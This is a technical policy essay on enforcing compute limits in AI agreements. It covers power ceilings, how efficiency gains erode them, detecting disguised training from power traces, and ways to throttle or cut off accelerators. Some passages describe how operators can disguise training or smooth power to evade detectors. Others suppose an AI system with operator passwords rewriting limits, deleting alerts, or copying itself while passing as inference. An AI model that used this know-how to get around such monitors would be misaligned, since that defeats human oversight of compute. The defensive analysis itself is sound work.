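In 2021, NVIDIA also restricted the use of its graphics cards for mining Ethereum, when cryptocurrency miners were buying the cards in large numbers. In *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers*, NVIDIA's Matt Wuebbling announced that new RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards would have a reduced hash rate, the speed at which a card does mining calculations. Cards that customers had already bought were not affected. NVIDIA removed the limiter through a driver update in 2022, after Ethereum had stopped using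 mining, as reported in PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs*. A limit that a driver can remove is a setting, however hard it is for customers to change, and would not qualify as a fixed ceiling in an AI agreement.

### Margin only, ceiling only, or both

In this invented example, a site's approved programs draw 7 megawatts on an ordinary day and 10 at full load, but the site has enough chips and wiring to draw 15. A margin-only design uses a controller that allows 5 percent more power than the declared work should need, for a limit of 7.35 megawatts on an ordinary day. A ceiling-only design cuts off the power feed at 10.5 megawatts. The combined design uses the same 5 percent margin and a ceiling of 12 megawatts.

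| Design | Room for undeclared work on an ordinary day | Room if an intruder controls the controller | Approved upgrade to 11 megawatts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin only | 0.35 MW | 8 MW | Needs a new baseline |
| Ceiling only, at 10.5 MW | 3.5 MW | 3.5 MW (there is no controller) | Needs a larger feed |
| Margin with a 12 MW ceiling | 0.35 MW | 5 MW | Needs a new baseline |

The margin is usually the tighter limit, because it can follow the load down when the site is quiet. It fails if the meter breaks and reads zero, or if an AI system with the operator's passwords rewrites the limit, but the ceiling still holds in both cases. The ceiling also limits the effect of gradual baseline inflation. If each update adds 2 percent, the seventh would raise a full-load limit of 10.5 megawatts past the 12-megawatt ceiling, and further increases would have no effect. Neither limit stops an operator who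 secretly connects a second supply.

Even in the combined design, an intruder could use 5 megawatts, enough for about 7,000 H100s. Lowering the ceiling to 10.5 megawatts would reduce that to 3.5 megawatts but would block the upgrade. The best gap between the two limits therefore depends on how much growth the parties expect to approve before they next rebuild the feed.

How much legitimate work the site loses depends heavily on how long it stays off after a trip. If the margin causes one false trip of the whole site each month, and each trip loses an hour of work, the site loses 12 hours a year, or 0.14 percent of its time. If the site has to stay off for a two-day review after each trip, it loses 24 days a year, or 6.6 percent. A ceiling half a megawatt above full load would cause few false trips. But if rebuilding the feed for the 11-megawatt upgrade takes six months, the operator goes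 without half a megawatt for that time, which is about 2.3 percent of what the upgraded site could do in a year. The combined design has the same false trips as the margin but avoids the wait.

Combining a fixed ceiling with the controller looks best for most sites, provided the operator can restart quickly after an obvious false trip. A ceiling alone makes sense where the load hardly changes, or where the parties cannot agree on who should run the controller.

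### How a ceiling in watts ages

Developers get more out of each watt every year, so a fixed power ceiling becomes less strict over time. New chips are one reason. Aguirre estimates that 10^18 operations a second requires about 1,000 H100s but only about 100 of the newer B200s. At 700 watts for an H100 and 1,000 for a B200, the power needed falls from 700 kilowatts to 100. However, the B200 estimate appears to assume 4-bit numbers, which that chip processes four times as fast as 16-bit ones. With 16-bit numbers on both chips, operations per joule would increase by a factor of about 1.75 instead of seven.

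An operator can also speed up its chips without buying anything by switching to a smaller number format. Moving from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers has usually doubled a chip's speed. In a reply on the LessWrong thread *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Vladimir Nesov puts the ratio at 4.4 for NVIDIA's new Rubin chips. Not every calculation works well in the smaller format, so the gain will be lower for some programs.

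Better algorithms reduce the number of operations needed. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that training an image classifier to the level of AlexNet, a landmark 2012 system, took 44 times less computation in 2019 than in 2012. Hardware improving at the pace of Moore's law would have become 11 times as efficient over those seven years, for a combined gain of about 480 times.

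Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, made a more recent estimate for general-purpose models. They used scores from 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on one scale of capability, and then related capability to training computation:

capability = k × ln(F) + b

F is the number of training operations, k is how much capability rises with more computation, and b is the quality of the algorithms. The researchers estimated k at 0.168 from three families of Meta's Llama models, because the models within each family differ in size but share a training recipe. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The computation needed for a given capability therefore falls each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six. After two years, a given amount of computation can produce a capability that would have needed about 36 times as much at the start.

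That figure is very uncertain. Estimates range from no improvement to a fiftyfold gain each year, mostly because the three Llama families give different values of k. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the family that gives the fastest progress but had no strong reason to exclude it.

The table applies the central estimates, one after another, to the 12-megawatt ceiling. It assumes that all the power goes to the accelerators and that each H100 performs 4×10^14 useful operations a second.

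| Change, added to those above it | Time to train a model that first needed 10^26 operations |
|---|---|
| H100s with 16-bit numbers | 169 days |
| New chips with 1.75 times the operations per joule | 96 days |
| 8-bit numbers at twice the speed | 48 days |
| Two years of algorithmic progress at sixfold a year | 1.3 days |

A training run of 10^26 operations is already enough for a very capable model. Jared Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, wrote for Anthropic that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer operations than that, including some that advanced the frontier. A 12-megawatt site, less than a tenth the size of Meta's 150-megawatt data centre, could therefore have trained most of them in under six months using Anthropic's methods. If the number of operations needed keeps falling sixfold a year, a model that takes 10^26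 today would take about 3×10^24 in two years, which is below the EU threshold.

backslashN considers Kaplan's figures bad news for international agreements that rely on checking computation, because clusters too small to be monitored may soon be enough to train dangerous models. Nesov replies that the statement covers most of the models, and that the largest may have used more. A ceiling could then still hold back the most capable systems after it had stopped affecting the rest.

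Algorithms may also improve more slowly under a cap. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements help little in small training runs and much more in large ones. A developer confined to small runs would therefore gain less than sixfold a year. Ho and colleagues had too little data to test whether the gain depends on scale, so they assumed it is the same at every scale.

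Research also needs computation. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which the speed of software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research computation^0.45. If a cap halved research computation and nothing else changed, progress would run at 73 percent of its former speed, and a sixfold yearly gain would become about 3.7-fold. After two years, the same computation would be worth about 14 times as much, instead of 36 times. Capping a whole site's power therefore has an advantage over limiting individual training runs, because it also restricts experiments. The benefit shrinks if developers outside the cap publish their methods.

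A fixed ceiling can therefore slow AI progress without stopping it. Ho and colleagues estimate that leading models gain 0.55 points a year on their scale, and that better algorithms alone would add about 0.3 points a year if training compute stayed constant. For comparison, the gap between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 is 0.56 points.

### Lowering the ceiling on a schedule

To keep a certain level of capability out of reach, the ceiling has to fall as fast as efficiency rises. If efficiency rose sixfold each year, a 12-megawatt ceiling would have to fall to 2 megawatts after one year and a third of a megawatt after two, even if chips did not improve. Aguirre proposes hard limits of 10^27 operations in total and 10^20 per second, "adjustable as appropriate", and accepts that better algorithms may require lower ones.

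Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended that laws on large AI developers use a lower threshold of 10^25 operations, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a threshold of 10^26 could miss some capable models. He expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains its models more efficiently.

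Other researchers expect that thresholds will have to rise. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models will have passed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028. Epoch AI, a research organisation, concludes that regulators must either cope with a large number of models or increase the threshold over time. Researchers disagree partly because thresholds serve different purposes. A regulator that wants reports on only the few leading models has to raise the threshold as the frontier advances, but a cap meant to prevent a particular capability has to fall over time.

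The strongest reason to agree on reductions in advance is that the ceiling may stop being useful before later negotiations finish. Operators would also know how much equipment to buy. But nobody knows how fast the ceiling should fall. Across the range that Ho and colleagues give, the correct ceiling after one year could be from 0.24 to 12 megawatts. A schedule based on measured progress would adapt better, though it would reward developers for hiding their best algorithms.

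Steep reductions would also stop much harmless work, because a power ceiling limits inference for ordinary customers as much as it limits training. Ansari cites a warning that lowering limits far enough to cover small dangerous systems would disrupt many academic and business users.

Halving the ceiling every year would be more realistic. After two years the site would have 3 megawatts, which at the central estimate would be equivalent to 108 megawatts at the start, or nine times the original ceiling. Capability would still rise, but more slowly than under a constant ceiling, which by then would be equivalent to 36 times the original. If the site had twelve separate 1-megawatt feeds, an inspector could make the reductions without relying on software, by disconnecting and sealing six feeds after the first year and three more after the second.

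## Checking what kind of work runs below the limit

A chip drawing 650 watts under a 770-watt limit may be answering customers' questions or training an undeclared model, and the controller allows both. An agreement that permits inference but restricts training therefore needs another test. The most promising tests measure how the power draw varies from moment to moment.

Training on a page of text should use about three times as much energy as running inference on it. Rahman and Tajdari explain that inference only runs the text through the model, while training also works backwards to calculate how each weight should change, which takes about twice as much computation as the forward run. But the verifier does not know how many pages the machine has processed, and an inference service that processed three times as many in the same time would draw about as much power.

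Other fixed measures have the same weakness. Rahman and Tajdari tested 286 non-training configurations on an H100. In 101 of them, or 35 percent, the amount of arithmetic per byte of memory traffic fell within the range typical of training.

### How training shows up in the power draw

In a large training run, thousands of accelerators work on one model. During each iteration, every accelerator processes its own share of the data, and then all of them exchange results before any can continue. They draw much less power during the exchange. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (Ko and Zhu, 2025) models this cycle from published measurements. In the model, the cycle repeats about once a second, computing takes up 55 to 80 percent of it, and the power draw falls by about 30 percent for the rest. Jensen and colleagues describe much deeper drops, in which a large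 cluster sheds 80 to 95 percent of its load.

On a busy inference service, the software adds and removes customers' requests at every step, so the steps keep changing and the fluctuations spread over many frequencies instead of repeating at a regular interval.

Regular cycles in a data centre's power use can be visible well outside the site. Mishra, Pudasaini and colleagues (2026), in *Discerning Real-World Data Center Load Behavior*, studied power swings at a substation that serves a data centre in the territory of Dominion Energy, a US utility. Longer records showed that the data centre's load was cycling, although the swings had appeared after a power line failed and had looked like an unstable grid. Cheerla and Yogarathnam (2026), in *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?*, put the frequency at about 0.40 hertz, or one cycle every two and a half seconds. Grid companies already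 widely use phasor measurement units to detect oscillations between about 0.1 and 2 hertz, a range that includes this frequency, according to NASPI, a North American group that works on synchronised grid measurements.

Another sign of training is visible on a single chip, whose power draw dips briefly at the end of each iteration. The dip occurs because the optimizer, the part of the training program that adjusts the weights, reads and writes a lot of memory but does little arithmetic. Inference never changes the weights, so it has no such step. Gargiulo and Kulp found that this dip distinguishes training more clearly than anything else in the trace.

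### Reading the pattern on individual GPUs

Gargiulo and Kulp's probe cannot measure a steady current, so they had to identify what the chip was doing without knowing how much power it drew. In September 2026 they published 930 five-second recordings from one H200. The recordings cover 17 openly available language models with 4 to 21 billion weights, each running inference and three kinds of training, plus 25 non-AI activities such as sorting numbers or sitting idle.

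The researchers used a random forest, a program in which many decision trees vote on the answer, to separate AI from non-AI work and then training from inference. On models not in its training data, it was right 97 percent of the time. Always answering "training" would have been right for 55 percent of the recordings. Sampling 10 million times a second was unnecessary, since accuracy was still about 95 percent at 38,000.

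Gargiulo and Kulp recorded inference only while models processed prompts, not while they generated answers. A real chatbot generates answers constantly, so the 97 percent figure may not hold for a working service. The probe could also reveal confidential information, since other researchers have used similar physical measurements to reconstruct a model's structure and even its weights. A company would have good reason to object to a foreign inspector recording its chips in such detail.

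Rahman and Tajdari collected more kinds of data but sampled much less often. Once a second, they read nine of the GPU's own counters, including power, temperature, clock speed, memory use and traffic to the rest of the computer. Their 1,404 runs covered nine NVIDIA models, from a laptop GPU to the B200, in machines with up to eight GPUs. Their classifier, also a random forest, was 98.2 percent accurate over 30-second periods and almost as accurate over five-second periods. It still classified at least 99 percent of ordinary work correctly on GPU models that they had left out of its training data.

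These counters do not expose a model's weights or data, but the results hold only if the operator cannot forge the readings. Even if the readings are genuine, a meter at the wall socket would also measure power drawn outside the GPU, which the GPU's own counter misses. Rahman and Tajdari compared the two on one desktop computer. The rest of the computer drew 68 to 80 watts during ordinary AI and scientific work but 180 to 230 watts during some of the disguised training.

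The classifier also mistook other work for training 3.06 percent of the time. If a verifier checked 10,000 accelerators every 30 seconds and all of them were doing permitted work, that rate would produce about 880,000 false alarms a day, too many for any verifier to act on separately. The real number would depend on the mix of programs, because a classifier tends to make the same mistake about the same program.

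### Finding the cycle at the building's meter

A verifier would prefer one meter for a whole facility to thousands of probes. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested the single-meter approach in simulation, modelling training with Ko and Zhu's model and inference with one of their own. In each simulated facility, one main job used 90 percent of the AI computing capacity and eight small training and fine-tuning jobs shared the rest. The task was to decide from five minutes of readings whether the main job was training or inference.

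The frequency of the training cycle drifts because one overheated chip or congested link delays all the others. A test that looked for a fixed frequency detected 98 percent of training runs when the cycle was steady, but only 23 percent when its frequency typically drifted by 0.4 hertz. The researchers therefore used Viterbi tracking, a method from sonar and gravitational-wave astronomy that can follow a drifting frequency.

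They cut the five-minute record into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds each. In every frame, they measured how strongly the power fluctuated at each of 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 hertz, and compared each frequency with the frame's median:

L = ln(strength at this frequency / median strength in this frame)

A computer then chooses one frequency in each frame so as to get the highest possible score:

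score = (sum of L over all frames − number of frequency steps between frames) / 36

A step is one sixteenth of a hertz. Training produces a strong fluctuation whose frequency changes slowly, so the computer can follow it from frame to frame and lose few points. During inference, the strongest frequency usually jumps between frames, so following it loses more points than it gains. In one example, inference scored 0.73, below the threshold of about 0.91 for classifying a record as training.

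The researchers set the threshold so that 1 percent of the records without a large training run would exceed it. With that threshold, they detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs, however much the frequency varied within the range they tested.

The meter has to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. With one-second averages, detection fell to 32 percent, because each average covers about one full cycle and the ups and downs cancel. The one-minute averages that suit a power limit would also remove these swings, so the verifier has to store the fast readings separately. Existing equipment may not provide readings this fast. Meta, for example, logs its racks' one-second averages only every few seconds, according to Ardestani and colleagues.

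Two readings a second is also a bare minimum. Many meters filter out rapid changes before sampling, and these would need about 3.4 readings a second to cover the whole frequency range. Ten a second seems a sensible specification and would produce fewer than a million readings a day.

### How repeated readings add up

A day contains 288 five-minute periods, so at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent per period, an honest facility would cause about three false alarms a day. A disguised run might exceed the threshold in only a minority of periods. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combine the results over time instead of acting on any single result.

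They compare each period's score with 5,000 scores from simulated facilities without a large training run. Let p be, roughly, the share of those scores that are at least as high. The period then receives a factor

e = 1/(2√p)

and the verifier multiplies the factors together as they arrive. A score in the top 1 percent multiplies the total by 5, one exactly at the top quarter leaves it unchanged, and the lowest possible score halves it. An alarm sounds when the total passes 1,000. If two periods in a row score higher than all 5,000 comparison records, each contributes a factor of about 35, and the alarm sounds after ten minutes.

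The threshold of 1,000 comes from Ville's inequality. At an honest facility, the factors average 1. If the periods are independent, the chance that the total reaches 1,000 is at most one in a thousand, no matter how long the verifier watches. In the simulations, three of 2,000 honest facilities (0.15 percent) set off an alarm within a day, which is consistent with that limit.

Kimpson and colleagues tried eight ways of disguising a training run, each at various strengths. In 43 of the 46 combinations of method and strength, they still detected training in at least 95 percent of five-minute periods. The strongest disguise, a variant they tested separately, hid training in 73 percent of periods. The combined test still caught 44 percent of runs disguised this way within an hour, 75 percent within six hours and 87 percent within a day. For nearly all of the 13 percent it missed, the total did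 not tend to grow, so watching for longer would not have helped.

A verifier would have to restart this calculation regularly. Although the factors at an honest facility average 1, three quarters of them are below 1, so their product usually shrinks. After a typical honest day it would be around 10^-24, and a training run that began the next morning would have to reverse that whole decline before it could cause an alarm. Restarting every day solves the problem but gives each facility a one-in-a-thousand chance of a false alarm each day. At the rates above, that would be one false alarm per facility every two or three years.

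The three studies give the following results for ordinary and disguised training:

| Study | Ordinary work | Hardest disguise | Cost of disguise to the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gargiulo and Kulp, one GPU | 97% classified correctly | 48–88% detected, or 98–100% with an extra rule | Training runs 28–69% slower, depending on the disguise |
| Rahman and Tajdari, up to eight GPUs | 98.2% classified correctly, including disguises already known to the classifier | 43–87% detected when the operator had studied an earlier version of the classifier | No figure |
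| Kimpson and colleagues, simulated facility | At least 96% of training detected in five minutes | 87% detected within a day | 93% more computation for the same result |

Most of the detectors' failures involve disguises that are new to them. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier detected every disguise once its training data included examples of it, but averaged 92 percent on disguises they had held back. Gargiulo and Kulp's extra rule, which checks directly for the optimizer's dip, caused some additional false alarms on recordings they had not used to calibrate it. A verifier should expect to update its detector as operators invent new disguises, and should keep the current version secret.

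The extra computation a disguise requires matters as much as the detection rate, particularly under a power cap. If a training run would normally take 90 days at a capped site, a disguise that needs 93 percent more computation stretches it to about 174 days, which gives the verifier nearly three extra months to find other evidence. However, the 93 percent figure comes from a model with only 30 million weights, and it fell to 81 percent after the researchers tuned the training settings. Nobody knows how much extra computation the disguise would need for a frontier model, and a government that badly wanted one might accept a run that takes twice as long.

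### Innocent work that looks like training

Training is not the only work with a regular cycle. Kimpson and colleagues simulated five other loads and classified them with three different methods, all of which had separated training from ordinary inference perfectly. Every method labelled all five as training in at least 97 percent of the records:

- a program that does everything training does but discards the new weights
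- a program that calculates how the weights should change but never changes them
- a non-AI program that repeats a heavy calculation at regular intervals
- a power controller that keeps switching the draw up and down
- an inference service whose requests arrive in regular waves

A better classifier would not solve this, because any method that uses only power readings has to treat two programs with the same readings alike. Faster sampling would not help with the program that discards its new weights either, because that program also runs the optimizer.

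The discarding program is unlikely in practice, since few people would pay for training and throw away the result. The other cases are more plausible. Companies process large batches of documents overnight. Some services reserve a group of servers for reading prompts, and those servers may repeat the same steps in unison. An honest company that switched to either arrangement could suddenly appear to be training.

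Equipment can also create a cycle by itself. The researchers measured one between 0.31 and 0.45 hertz on a real A100, caused by the card's own power management. This should matter less in a large cluster, because independent cycles on 10,000 cards partly cancel and add up to only about 100 times the strength of one, while a training cycle shared by all the cards adds up to 10,000 times. Equipment that serves the whole building can also create a cycle. Cheerla and Yogarathnam describe an oscillation of about 14.7 hertz that spread from a data centre into the grid for two hours, which the owner traced to the backup power system. That frequency is too high to be mistaken for the training cycle, but similar equipment might produce a slower one.

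Gravitational-wave observatories keep a list of frequencies that their own instruments produce, and they ignore signals at those frequencies. A verifier could make such a list for each facility during commissioning. But the verifier could no longer detect real training at any frequency on the list, so the list should be short and each entry should have a confirmed physical cause.

If an agreement allows a company to fine-tune models or train small ones, the detector will also find training cycles that break no rule. Its results don't show how large the model is or how long the company intends to train it. For that, the verifier would need the energy record, but the separate study by Kimpson and colleagues found that this record only loosely limits the possible amount of hidden computation.

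### From simulations to a working data centre

No published study has tested a detector on the power supply of a real facility during a large training run. The single-GPU experiments cannot replace such a test, because a GPU working alone never has to wait for others. On one A100, the iteration cycle changed a draw of about 370 watts by only a few watts, or 0.4 percent, compared with about 30 percent in the simulated cluster. If the simulation is right, training might be easier to detect from a facility's power draw than from a single GPU's.

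There is little evidence either way. Ko and Zhu's training model agrees in general terms with public power traces and with what data centre engineers report, but facility owners keep detailed measurements secret. The inference model has even less support, because Kimpson and colleagues chose the size of its fluctuations, and the false-alarm rate depends on that choice. In a related field, Cheerla and Yogarathnam reviewed 160 documents on how data centres respond to grid disturbances. They found no case in which anyone had finalised a model of a particular facility and then successfully tested it against a new, independently measured event.

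Real training cycles may also be slower than the simulated ones. The detector covers cycles of roughly 0.6 to 3.3 seconds, whereas some large clusters reportedly have power swings tens of seconds apart. The verifier can search for slower cycles by using longer frames, but would then need longer records.

The most serious gap is that honest operators are under pressure to remove the swings the detector looks for. Fuller (2026) explains in *Emerging Performance Requirements from a Utility Perspective* that periodic swings from data centres can set off oscillations in the power system. Fuller's employer, the US utility Southern Company, limits these swings to 10 megawatts at frequencies between 0.1 and 5 hertz, according to Cheerla and Yogarathnam. A swing just under that limit would still be visible at a large site, making up nearly 10 percent of a 100-megawatt load. Ardestani and colleagues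 found that Meta's smoothing program went further and completely removed the training pulses of a very large cluster.

Kimpson and colleagues tested partial smoothing but not a completely flat load. If the smoothing equipment is between the chips and the building's meter, the verifier can add a meter between that equipment and the chips. If the smoothing happens on the chips themselves, there is nowhere to put such a meter, and the verifier would have to rely on protected counters or other checks of the declared work. An agreement should therefore never treat a flat reading as proof that no training is happening.

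### Inspection or automatic cut-off

Given the present evidence, a detected training pattern should lead to an inspection, not an automatic cut-off. Suppose a verifier monitors many sites for a total of 10,000 site-days, and hidden training takes place on ten of those site-days. At the simulated rates for the strongest disguise, the test would catch about nine of the ten and raise about 15 false alarms. With an automatic cut-off, most of the sites that lost power would be innocent, even though the false-alarm rate is only 0.15 percent.

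Look-alike work would cause systematic errors. A company whose inference happens to run in regular waves would set off the alarm every day, and collecting more readings would only make the wrong result look more certain. An inspector could settle the question by checking the job's records, repeating part of the declared work or examining saved copies of the weights.

Waiting for an inspector does little harm, since a large training run takes weeks or months. If the inspection took place within three days of the alarm, the operator of a 90-day run would gain about 3 percent of the computation it needed. Because an inspection does less harm than an unnecessary cut-off, which could interrupt every customer of the site, the verifier can set a more sensitive threshold for inspections and accept more false alarms.

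Some responses can still be automatic. The monitor could preserve the detailed power record, notify both parties and block any increase in the baseline until the inspection is over. If the operator refused to admit the inspectors by an agreed deadline, officials could order a cut-off because of the refusal, without proving what the pattern meant.

The case for a fast response is stronger when the threat is an AI system acting against its operators, but these detectors would do little to stop such a system. They are designed to detect training, and a finished model that was planning an attack or copying itself to other machines would be running inference, which they would classify as permitted. A power cap would still limit how much of that work the model could do, so the level of power is a better trigger for an automatic response than the type of work.

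## Cutting or reducing the power when the limit is passed

When a reading passes the limit, the controller can respond with anything from sending a message to opening a circuit breaker. Mild responses preserve the operator's data, so a false trip does little harm, but they rely on hardware or software inside the monitored machine. Severe responses can work from outside the machine, but they destroy unsaved work.

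| Response | Takes effect in | Data on the chip | Restart | Stage of development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | Seconds | Kept | Not needed | In use |
| Power capping through lower clock speed and voltage | Milliseconds to seconds | Kept | Automatic | In use |
| Limits on the chip's internal memory | Microseconds | Kept | Automatic | Simulated |
| Stopping the clock | Nanoseconds | Kept while the supply stays on | Nanoseconds | In use to save energy |
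| Power gating | Nanoseconds | Lost, except in a sleep mode | Nanoseconds, plus time to reload data | In use in parts of processors; simulated for AI accelerators |
| Switching off a board or server | Up to a few seconds | Lost | Minutes | In use |
| Opening the supply to a rack or building | Under a second | Lost, unless backup power takes over | Minutes to hours | In use |

The speed of the switch rarely matters for a power cap. A controller that averages its readings over a minute can take most of that minute to detect the excess, so it makes little difference whether the switch then takes a microsecond or a second. How the response affects data and how easily someone can bypass it matter much more.

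An alert leaves the power unchanged and helps only if the operator wants to comply. It should go to the verifier as well as the operator, because an AI system with the operator's passwords could delete the operator's copy.

### Slowing the chip

Power capping lowers the clock speed, which also lets the chip run at a lower voltage. Switching power is proportional to the clock speed and to the square of the voltage, so reducing clock speed and voltage by 10 percent each cuts switching power by 27 percent (0.9³ = 0.729) while slowing the chip by only about 10 percent.

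Data centres have used power capping for years, because it lets them install more servers than their wiring could supply at full load. IBM has offered it in servers since 2007, and Meta has run a system across all its data centres since 2013, according to Ma, Subramaniyan and Wang, in *Power Capping of GPU Servers for Machine Learning Inference Optimization*. Their own controller works as a loop. A meter reports the server's average power over the last period, the controller calculates new clock speeds, and the chips switch to them. The calculation uses a simple model:

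new power = old power + A × change in clock speed

Here A is the change in power, in watts, for each megahertz change in clock speed. The researchers measure it by varying one clock at a time. In an invented example, if A is 0.5 and a chip draws 810 watts under a 770-watt limit, the controller lowers the clock by 80 megahertz. It then measures again, because A depends on the program. On a server with one ordinary processor and one GPU, the model accounted for 96 percent of the variation in power.

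A power cap cuts computation by much less than it cuts power. *Sustainable Supercomputing for AI* (Zhao, Samsi and colleagues, 2024) cites a test that trained BERT, an early language model, on GPUs limited to 60 percent of their maximum power. Training took only 8.5 percent longer and used 12.5 percent less energy. These figures imply that the average draw fell by about 19 percent rather than 40, presumably because the GPUs had not been running at maximum power all the time. The Flatiron Institute, a research centre in New York, lowered the limit on one cluster from 400 to 225 watts per GPU and kept 90 percent of its performance.

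How much computation a server can do under a power cap also depends on which chip is slowed. Ma and colleagues ran an image classifier on a desktop GPU. It processed 5.3 images a second at 406 watts when they slowed mainly the CPU, and 6.4 images a second at 415 watts when they slowed both the CPU and GPU moderately. A skilled operator could therefore recover some of the computation lost to a cap on the whole server by adjusting how much each chip is slowed.

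Power capping suits accidental excesses but only weakly penalizes deliberate ones, because an operator can add undeclared work, let the controller hold the chip at its limit, and lose little speed. The controller should therefore count how often it slows each chip. Zhao and colleagues warn that users may respond to slower GPUs by asking for more of them, so a site with spare accelerators also needs a limit on its total power.

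On current GPUs, software sets the power limit through tools such as nvidia-smi. An AI system that controls the server could raise the limit again, so the verifier has to check with its own meter that the power fell.

### Restricting the chip's memory

A chip also slows down if its arithmetic circuits have to wait for data. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, a Princeton University study, tested this on a simulated A100 by restricting two kinds of memory on the chip: the L2 cache, which all the processing units use, and the shared memory inside each unit. The study measured the effect separately for the two phases of inference, in which a language model first reads a prompt and then writes an answer.

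| Restriction | Speed lost while reading | Speed lost while writing | Cycles to settle | Added flip-flops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-eighth of the L2 cache | 80% | 3% | About 80,000 | 5,120 |
| One-eighth of the L2 cache's output rate | 66% | 19% | 5,000–7,000 | 10,400 |
| One-eighth of the shared memory's access ports | 63% | 17% | About 5,000 | None |
| Eight times the normal L2 delay | 3% | 80% | Not given | 10,680 |

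A flip-flop is a circuit that stores one bit, and an A100 has tens of billions of transistors, so the added hardware is negligible. At the A100's clock speed of 1,410 megahertz, 80,000 cycles last about 57 microseconds. Reducing the cache takes longest because data already in the blocked part stays usable until new data replaces it.

No single restriction slows both phases by much more than half, so a controller would need to apply at least two. Most pairs of restrictions slow the chip by less than multiplying their separate effects would predict, because one bottleneck hides the other. But shrinking the L2 cache and slowing the main memory together has a larger effect than predicted, because a smaller cache forces the chip to use main memory more often.

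The study argues that a full shutdown is too drastic and disruptive for many threats, and that a single kill switch is a single point of failure. A gradual response also suits cases where nobody is sure what an AI system intends. At one-fifth of normal speed, a one-hour attack takes five hours, which gives people time to investigate. The restrictions slowed six non-AI programs far less than the language models, except for one scientific program that relies heavily on shared memory.

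These are good reasons to slow a chip first, but a shutdown is still needed, because a dangerous model at one-fifth speed is still running and its operator could make up the loss with five times as many chips. The researchers argue that rewriting a program would recover little speed, because the programs they tested already adapt well to the hardware, but they did not test one written to get around the restrictions. They also tested only inference, not training. Training uses arithmetic heavily, as the reading phase does, so the first three restrictions would probably slow it too.

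A power meter may not show how well the restrictions work, because a stalled chip still draws power. The verifier would need some evidence of the chip's speed as well as its power draw.

### Stopping the clock and gating the power

If the clock stops, the circuits stop switching and the chip does no more arithmetic. The data stays in place as long as the power stays on, so work can resume almost immediately. The main memory still needs power and regular refreshing (every 3.9 microseconds in one common type), or it loses its contents.

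Stopping a chip's clock could still leave it drawing substantial power, because current leaks through transistors even when they aren't switching. Xue and Huang (2025), in *ReGate*, simulated AI accelerators modelled on Google's tensor processing units and found that leakage and other constant losses made up 30 to 72 percent of the energy used while the chips were busy.

Power gating removes most of this draw by placing a transistor as a switch between a circuit and either its supply or ground. When the switch opens, the circuit loses power and any data in its registers or memory. A sleep mode lowers the voltage instead of removing it, which keeps the data but allows more leakage.

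Xue and Huang designed switches for each part of an accelerator and calculated how quickly they would work. A single arithmetic element turns on or off in one clock cycle, a full grid of them in 10, and the main memory controller in 60. One of the chips they modelled runs at 1,750 megahertz, so 60 cycles take 34 nanoseconds. The switches and their controls would add about 3.3 percent to a chip's area.

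ReGate is designed to save energy, and it saves 15.5 percent on average. It would need changes before a power cap could use it, because a switched-off circuit wakes up whenever a program needs it, and programs can also turn circuits on directly. In a power cap, the switch would have to ignore every software request until the verifier authorised a restart. The switch could be slower than ReGate's because it would rarely open, but its transistors would still have to carry the full working current.

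The best on-chip cut-off would probably cut power to all the circuits that do arithmetic and leave the main memory in its self-refresh mode. That would stop the computation but preserve the model's weights, both for a quick restart and as evidence. The cut-off would have to cover the vector units, which normally handle simpler operations, because they can also run small matrix multiplications. The control logic would have to stay on, as it does in ReGate, so that the chip could receive a restart order. No current accelerator offers such a cut-off to a verifier.

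### Switching off servers and buildings

A verifier can switch off an existing server by putting a contactor, a heavy-duty relay, in its supply cable and controlling the contactor separately from the server. No program on the server can then restore the power. Cutting the power erases the accelerators' memory. Once power returns, the server has to start up, check its hardware and reload the model, which typically takes minutes.

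The switch has to sit between the accelerators and every battery and generator, because data centres have backup power. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) sets reliability standards for the grid. According to its *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, some data centres have central battery systems of 2 to 5 megawatts, while others put batteries of 3 to 4 kilowatts in each rack. Diesel generators take over if the outage lasts. If a verifier only disconnected the building from the grid, the accelerators would keep running until the generators ran out of fuel.

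A switch for each server also limits the damage from a false trip. Cutting power to a whole rack makes sense when a server keeps drawing power after its own switch should have opened. Cutting power to the building should be a last resort, and even then the cooling should stay on until the machines have cooled down.

### Allowances that run out

The responses described so far work only when a person or system gives an order. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* instead describes a chip that stops unless it keeps receiving permission. Its author, James Petrie, points out that nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that is shielded, offline or in an unknown place.

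Each chip would contain thousands of small security blocks. A block generates a random number and sends it to an authority, usually through the chip's owner. If the authority approves further use, it signs a licence for that number. The block checks the signature and adds to its stored allowance, which falls by one with every operation. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops a simple but essential function, such as steering data to the correct part of the chip.

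A block needs about 9,000 logic gates, or just under 40,000 transistors, to check signatures. Ten thousand blocks would take up about 0.5 percent of an H100. Ansari sees redundancy as the design's main strength, but notes that the blocks are spread across the chip with no single tamper-proof boundary around them.

The off-switch would respond too slowly to replace a power cap. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so that a network failure does not stop legitimate work. A verifier who detected excess power use could refuse the next licence, but the chip would keep running until the current one ran out.

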